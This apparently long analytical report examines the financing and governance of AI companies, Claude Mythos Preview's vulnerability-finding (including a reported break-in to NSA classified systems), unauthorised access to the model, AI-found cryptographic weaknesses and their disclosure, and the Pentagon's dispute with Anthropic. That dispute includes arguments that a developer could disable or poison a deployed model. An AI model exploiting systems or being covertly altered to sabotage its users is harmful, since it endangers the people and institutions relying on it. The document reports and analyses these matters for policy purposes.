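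Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. In effect, they were lending to Meta. Clifford Chance (2026) wrote that in deals of this type "the bond tracks the tenant's own credit", and S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta. According to findvalue23, Beignet pays about 1.1 percentage points more interest than Meta pays on its own long-term bonds, or roughly $300 million a year on the full amount. Meta's rent has to cover that premium, so Meta is paying for the right to leave and for keeping the debt off its books.

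### Nearly $46 billion off the books

Meta estimates it could lose at most $45.99 billion on the venture, more than the whole campus will cost to build. That figure includes the guarantee, the initial rent, Meta's investment so far and its remaining share of construction. Meta's balance sheet for March 2026 showed only the $2.37 billion already invested.

American accounting rules allow Meta to leave the data centre's debt out of its accounts because a company must include another entity's debts only if it controls the activities that matter most to that entity's performance. Meta manages the construction and the property and will be the only tenant. But it concluded that the most important activity is finding new tenants or buyers if Meta leaves, and that it does not control this activity. Its auditor, EY, found this judgement "especially challenging" to assess but accepted it, according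 to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

The two largest rating agencies disagree about the result. S&P, which Beignet hired to analyse the deal, adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an independent appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. Moody's warned in February 2026 that company disclosures about such deals are "opaque" and that it might adjust its own debt calculations. Moody's has the better argument, because Meta is most likely to abandon Hyperion if demand for AI computing collapses, and other companies would then be abandoning data centres too. An appraisal made during a boom is a poor guide to what the campus would sell for in those conditions.

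After the change of ownership, advocacy groups asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to check whether Meta's guarantees to electricity customers still held. Entergy replied that its 15-year contract was irrevocable and that Meta's parent company guaranteed it, and the commission declined to investigate, according to Business Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn't warrant investigation*. Entergy's answer is reasonable for the first 15 years, but customers' main worry is what happens afterwards.

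### The wider build-out

Meta used the same structure in 2026 for a data centre in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock is the 80 per cent owner, the debt is $12.5 billion and the guarantee threshold is about $13 billion. Meta also expanded its plans for the Louisiana site to more than $50 billion, according to Biz New Orleans' *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Campus to $50B*.

In early 2026, the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, including Meta, were on course to spend more than $650 billion that year. Their lease commitments had doubled in 2025 to $969 billion, and IFR reported that more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. By late October their total commitments exceeded $3 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), though that figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated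 to AI.

Smaller companies have fewer ways to borrow. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised $2.3 billion in 2023 by pledging Nvidia processors as security and has since borrowed much more on similar terms. Chips are riskier security than buildings because newer models can make them obsolete within a few years. Lenders therefore also rely on the rental contracts, which protect them only if the customers can keep paying.

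Many of those customers have received money from their own suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Such deals can be sensible, since a supplier may know better than a bank whether a young customer will grow. But they also make demand look stronger than it is, because part of the supplier's revenue is money it invested in the customer.

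Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are another source of capital. In October 2025 a group that included BlackRock, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, with support from Kuwait's sovereign fund and Singapore's Temasek. Some of the money behind American data centres therefore belongs to foreign governments.

### The warning from the central banks' bank

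The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, became more worried about AI investment during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin by some of its economists, said the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". In June, the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* listed the sustainability of AI investment as one of four main pressure points in the world economy.

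The June report found that the largest companies' spending commitments were growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow. It attributed this partly to companies expecting only a few winners, which gives each a reason to spend more than it otherwise would. In the BIS's model of such a contest, total investment rises while the sector's combined gain shrinks and, in bad scenarios, becomes a loss. The report compared the boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, the late 1920s and the dotcom boom. In each case the technology was real, but investors put in more than commercial returns could justify, and a recession followed.

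The BIS was also concerned about a lack of transparency. It described data centre leases with exit clauses, whose terms companies usually disclose poorly, and warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once. Direct lending funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios. Banks lend to some of these funds and insurers invest in them, so losses could spread well beyond technology investors.

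Hyperion fits part of this description. Meta can exit the lease, and the bond documents are private. But Meta publishes the size of the guarantee every quarter, and it earned $26.8 billion in the first three months of 2026, so it can afford large losses. Weaker borrowers with similar obligations are a more immediate danger. The BIS warned about what would happen if AI disappoints investors, but it did not predict a crash. If AI succeeds commercially, the same financing will have left a few companies with an enormous strategic asset.

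### Does private money weaken governments?

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion today, and Congress had to appropriate the money. Meta raised a comparable sum for one campus from a handful of investment firms. A legislature cannot cut off money it does not provide, or attach conditions to it. Public budgets are still an imperfect check, because most members of Congress who voted for the Manhattan Project's money did not know what it was for.

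Governments may also become reluctant to restrain companies on which savings and growth depend. The BIS cites some estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to American economic growth in 2025. American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the late 1990s. The European Central Bank warned that rapid growth in private credit for AI would expose the euro area's insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. A minister who halted a major developer's work could therefore reduce the pensions of people who have never used its products. This gives governments an incentive not to intervene, but evidence that it has changed a particular government decision is harder to find.

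Investors have been more wary than this argument implies. By July 2026 the Hyperion bonds had fallen from more than 110 cents on the dollar to about 96, and the El Paso bonds had to pay about 7.5 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*. S&P cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk, citing the strain of its AI spending. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the losses partly to fears about returns on AI spending and partly to fears that the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data centre construction.

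Those falls show that AI companies depend on investors and that investors take elections seriously, but not that markets restrain dangerous conduct. Lenders charge more interest when they doubt they will be repaid, so a reckless project with a reliable tenant may borrow at a lower rate than a careful project without one. AI companies could also still raise money after the falls. Two weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest public offering on record.

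Governments can also buy influence directly. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, funded mostly by grants that Intel had yet to receive. But the government took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest in the company's success without much formal power to question its managers.

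### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus with the SEC that describes its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue if the prospectus is materially false or misleading. This comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a voluntary safety report does.

Anthropic filed its S-1 confidentially on 1 June 2026 and publicly on 26 October. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November. It owed $895.4 billion, and contracts with no fixed amount could add another $150 billion to $175 billion. The fixed obligations equal about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, though the company is growing very fast.

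The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to use SpaceX's computers over terms that extend into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic published these figures because it wanted to list its shares, not because an AI safety law required it to.

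More than 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was trying to sound normal and played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect a company from shareholders who might later say they weren't warned, and disclosing a risk this way does not oblige the company to reduce it.

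### Who can outvote the founders?

Shareholders can in principle remove directors, but the founders of leading AI companies have arranged to keep control. Meta has 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each and about 2.19 billion Class A shares with one vote each. Class B makes up 13 per cent of the shares but has 61 per cent of the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds nearly all of it. At Meta's 2025 meeting, the voting adviser Glass Lewis (2025) recommended that shareholders withhold support from one director because the board had failed to implement a shareholder proposal. The director could keep his seat as long as Zuckerberg supported him.

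Shareholder activists pressed Meta for years over children's safety, a serious problem, but their votes could not force the company to act. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

Going to court has become harder for shareholders too. In March 2025 Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, changed its law to protect more transactions with controlling shareholders from lawsuits and to limit which company records shareholders can inspect.

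Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, so buyers of ordinary shares cannot outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. But only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance, not the people affected.

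The Trust's independence has limits. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers had described that provision as a failsafe to protect stockholders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. So as long as most founders remain, the Trust is better understood as a check they have agreed to accept than as an authority over them.

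Nasdaq's rules also treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust, which Anthropic presents as a safeguard for the public, has power over the board. That status exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, a safeguard for investors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

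OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. After the reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent of the business and could appoint and remove its directors. At first the two boards had almost the same members, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, provided a stronger check. They negotiated conditions on safety and governance before allowing the reorganisation. These elected officials had a say in OpenAI's structure because its founders had chosen to make it a charity, which most of its competitors never were.

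### Should the public own shares?

If AI companies grow as their investors hope, public ownership could spread the gains. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a version of this in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay an annual tax, in shares, worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and a national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus contains a smaller, voluntary version, in which 5 per cent of the company's shares go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund's shares will carry no voting rights.

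Shares without votes give the public money but no means of questioning the company. They may weaken oversight, since a government whose citizens receive AI dividends has another reason to avoid decisions that would lower the share price. Votes would be more useful, but a public fund with 5 or 10 per cent of them could do little against founders who hold a majority.

A "golden share" suits accountability better because it gives a government a veto over specified decisions without a large investment. The US government obtained one in June 2025 when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel, and the president can use it to block decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI developer could cover a foreign takeover or the sale of its most capable models. But the U.S. Steel version leaves the veto largely to the president's discretion. An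 AI version would need published criteria and review by a court or legislature, because otherwise the company would answer to whoever held office without any agreed standard.

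## Cyber capabilities found by companies: Claude Mythos and the cryptography discoveries

Governments have long collected secret ways into other people's computers. The most valuable are zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to repair. Intelligence agencies look for zero-days or buy them from specialist brokers. In 2026 AI companies began finding serious flaws by the thousand. Later that year they also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects much of the internet's traffic, and they had to decide whom to tell first about these discoveries.

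### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model better than all but the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws, and able to do so without help. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

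A tool that finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time because they have to write a patch, test it and get users to install it. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected defenders first, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Roughly 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

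Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members and reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. Somebody still has to confirm and fix each flaw.

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems. On 11 June Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the general who heads the agency had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. Warner's account is second-hand and leaves out the test conditions, such as how much access the model had at the start. Even a much weaker result would be remarkable, given how carefully the government guards those systems.

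Anthropic withheld the model but told the public a good deal about it. It published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The website Claw Times reported that Anthropic had also privately warned US officials that certain kinds of attack had become much more likely in 2026. OpenAI later took a similar approach, saying in September that it would initially limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

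### Unauthorised access

Restricting a model protects people only if the restriction holds. A group on Discord gained access to Mythos and used it continuously, though not for cyberattacks, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Fortune. One security expert told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China already had. This was a guess, but the worry is reasonable because an intelligence service has more skill than most online forums and would keep its access secret. Anthropic had also left details of the model in a publicly accessible database before the launch, and it accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours.

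Security was still a concern in December. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start, and a spy who copied the model would end it without anyone noticing.

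### The cryptography discoveries

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. The RSA system, for example, depends on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind both RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, so in 2024 the US standards institute NIST finalised three "post-quantum" standards to replace them. Two of these depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

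Anthropic published its first cryptographic results on 28 July. Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum standard, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reported that the HAWK attack cut the estimated work of breaking the scheme's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication. Open publication worked well here because nobody yet depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already choosing new ones.

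By November an unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems. Anthropic shared the work with outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government. Rumours soon spread that AI had broken RSA. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted a scrambled form of its title. Others had unscrambled it by the next morning, according to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, and Anthropic published the work that evening. Over the weekend, more than 20 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess the work. They concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the new standards.

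The serious discoveries were in cryptography. On 2 December the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptography already in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum standards faster. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". None of the agencies named an algorithm. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve, which may hint at where the weakness lies.

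On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years early.

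The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported what they found. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the start of the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer, and if that is right, the public waited months for a warning.

The delay matters even though nobody can yet use the weaknesses widely, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, as the NSA warned in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Hospitals and dissidents who sent secrets under the old cryptography during those months cannot take them back.

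### The request to pause

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA began. VandeHei writes that Google had also reported progress, though less. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

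It is unclear whether the companies complied. AFP took their joint statement as a sign that they were still running tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The NSA has no general power to stop a private company's research, so it could only ask. But the same administration had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a company might hesitate to refuse.

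The joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully and allow time for repairs, but objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and if American companies stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but many cryptographers without such an interest would agree with her.

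Her argument about trust supports open research better than it supports what the companies are doing. Outside cryptographers could examine the lattice papers, but they cannot test or build on weaknesses whose details are secret. The closest thing to an independent check came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

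Her point about containment is stronger, since two rival companies independently made discoveries of this kind within months. But it does not address the fear of theft. A foreign agency that would need a year to find an attack might steal one in a day, and the companies' security is not yet good enough to rule that out. The NSA's idea of a small, closely guarded team is therefore easier to defend than a complete pause.

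The NSA has made a similar arrangement with a company before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers working on what became the Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful attack technique, now known as differential cryptanalysis. IBM designed its cipher to resist the technique and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990. The secrecy protected users of the American standard for more than 15 years, but designers elsewhere did not know to guard against the technique, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, proved easy to break with it.

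### How the US government decides whether to reveal a flaw

When an American agency finds a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep the flaw for spying and cyberattacks. The agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. An attack earlier that year had shown the danger of keeping a flaw secret. The NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling Microsoft. It warned the company in early 2017, but that April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool. Within weeks, attackers had built the tool into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals that had not installed Microsoft's fix.

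Under the 2017 rules, an agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. Agencies that disagree must discuss it, and the case then goes to a board of ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and State as well as the CIA. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. An agency that disputes the board's decision can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the product's maker within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider within a year.

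This process has serious weaknesses. It is an executive branch policy, so a president can change it without Congress, and it makes exceptions for flaws that agencies obtain under agreements with outside partners. In 2016, under the earlier rules, the FBI paid for a way into a terrorist's iPhone but did not buy the technical details, so it had nothing to submit for review. The public also learns very little. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it had kept.

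The process would not work easily for Mythos either. Glasswing's partners found more than 250 times as many serious flaws in about two months as the government disclosed in that whole year. Reviewing them one by one would delay repairs for no good reason. The process also deals with individual flaws the government holds, so it gives no guidance on who should have an AI system that finds them.

The cryptographic weaknesses are a closer match, because the NSA knew about them once the companies had reported them. No agency has announced that the board considered them. The NSA had a conflict of interest, since a weakness that few others know about could help it read foreign communications. It issued a public warning sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei, but only after months of secrecy. Nobody outside the government can tell what determined the timing.

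### Who should be protected first?

The case that the companies acted responsibly is fairly strong. Anthropic held back a model it could have sold and gave it to organisations whose software runs on billions of devices, so people outside Glasswing also benefit when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw. Anthropic sent the lattice work to independent experts and published it two weeks later. Publishing sooner would have been reckless if the attack had turned out to be practical, although critics blamed the company for weeks of unnecessary secrecy. With the more dangerous weaknesses, both companies told the government and accepted a delay in telling everyone else. Someone had to know first, and releasing everything at once would have helped attackers most.

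The objection is that a private company made a choice with public consequences and did not have to justify it to anyone. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are both launch partners and investors in Anthropic. Choosing them made sense because they supply so much of the world's software and hardware, but a public official who gave early protection to four investors in his own company would have to justify the decision. JPMorganChase got a head start over smaller banks that also hold people's savings. An organisation that Anthropic turned away could ask again, but it could not appeal to a public body.

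Early knowledge of a cryptographic weakness is also worth money. The warnings of early December rattled cryptocurrency markets because cryptocurrencies depend on the kind of cryptography involved. Stock exchanges have rules on trading with non-public information, but it is much less clear how such rules would apply to someone who holds a cryptocurrency and learns early of a mathematical weakness that affects it.

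In Bovens's terms, both companies behaved responsibly without being accountable. They chose to inform the US government and let it influence their timing on the cryptography, but they would probably have faced no legal penalty for waiting longer. A law could require developers to report such discoveries within a fixed time, though who received the reports would matter a great deal. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence services use the information. A safer law would send reports to an agency whose main job is defence and let a legislative committee later examine what the agency did with them.

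### What other countries received

All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. ITWeb reports that Anthropic later expanded the scheme to about 200 organisations, including NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. People in other countries benefit from fixes to widely used products, but a power company in Kenya or a tax office in Brazil also runs its own software, which Apple and Microsoft will not check.

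The US government did more than the companies to limit what allies received. Its order in June cut off Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners, without warning, according to TechSpot. It also locked Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, out of systems the institute was evaluating. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that in September the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure. This weakens the argument that a public body should decide who gets access. A government answers to its own citizens and has good reason to protect them first, while Anthropic, which sells its models abroad, has at least a commercial reason to consider foreigners.

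The joint statement mentions reports of the cryptographic weaknesses only to the US government. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those were questions for the NSA. Countries without such a partnership may have learned of it only from the public warning on 2 December, although their banks and ministries use much of the same cryptography.

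## Limits on military use: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was suing the American government when it briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In early March the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon would accept only the limits set by law. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could punish the company this way.

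### From contract to break

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded the two disputed uses. The Pentagon didn't treat those exclusions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

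That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses over the winter with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

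Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might make it supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the military should not force a company it considers a potential saboteur to supply its product.

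Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in another post and forbade anyone who does business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

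The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out such uses than about a planned operation.

Less is known about what rival companies accepted. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. Under Hegseth's January order, any company that has since signed an AI contract with the Pentagon should have agreed to "any lawful use". OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, but some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

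### What the designation means in law

Two statutes allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk, and Hegseth used both. Congress passed what is now section 3252 of the defence code in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also covers other agencies, and its wording is broader.

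| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
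| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

The designation removes Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and bars contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, though they may still use it for other customers. The boundary is unclear. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether an accounting tool built on Claude would count as part of performing a contract, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went much further than either statute, and government lawyers conceded in court that he had no authority to impose it.

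Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation under section 3252 unprecedented. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, describes the 2018 Act as rarely used and notes that the Pentagon bypassed ordinary procurement channels. A department in a dispute with an American supplier would normally end the contract, and it can bar the supplier from future work through procedures that include notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic was also an odd target for laws about hidden sabotage, because its restrictions were written into the terms under which the Pentagon already used Claude.

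### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, who had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Nobody in the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

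The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. But government lawyers had also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could not by itself explain the designation.

Michael's technical argument also failed. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before deployment. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same and that the Pentagon had no particular reason to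 suspect Anthropic.

Lin also held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system. Anthropic had no proper chance to respond before the punishment began. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Lin's order allows the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

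### The appeals court ruling

The designation under the 2018 Act survived in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic therefore manipulates the product's design by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and a dispute about its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

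Katsas accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and that a chance to respond afterwards was enough when the national security need was urgent. He rejected the retaliation claim because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a term it considered essential.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", that "otherwise manipulate" covers only deceptive or subversive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

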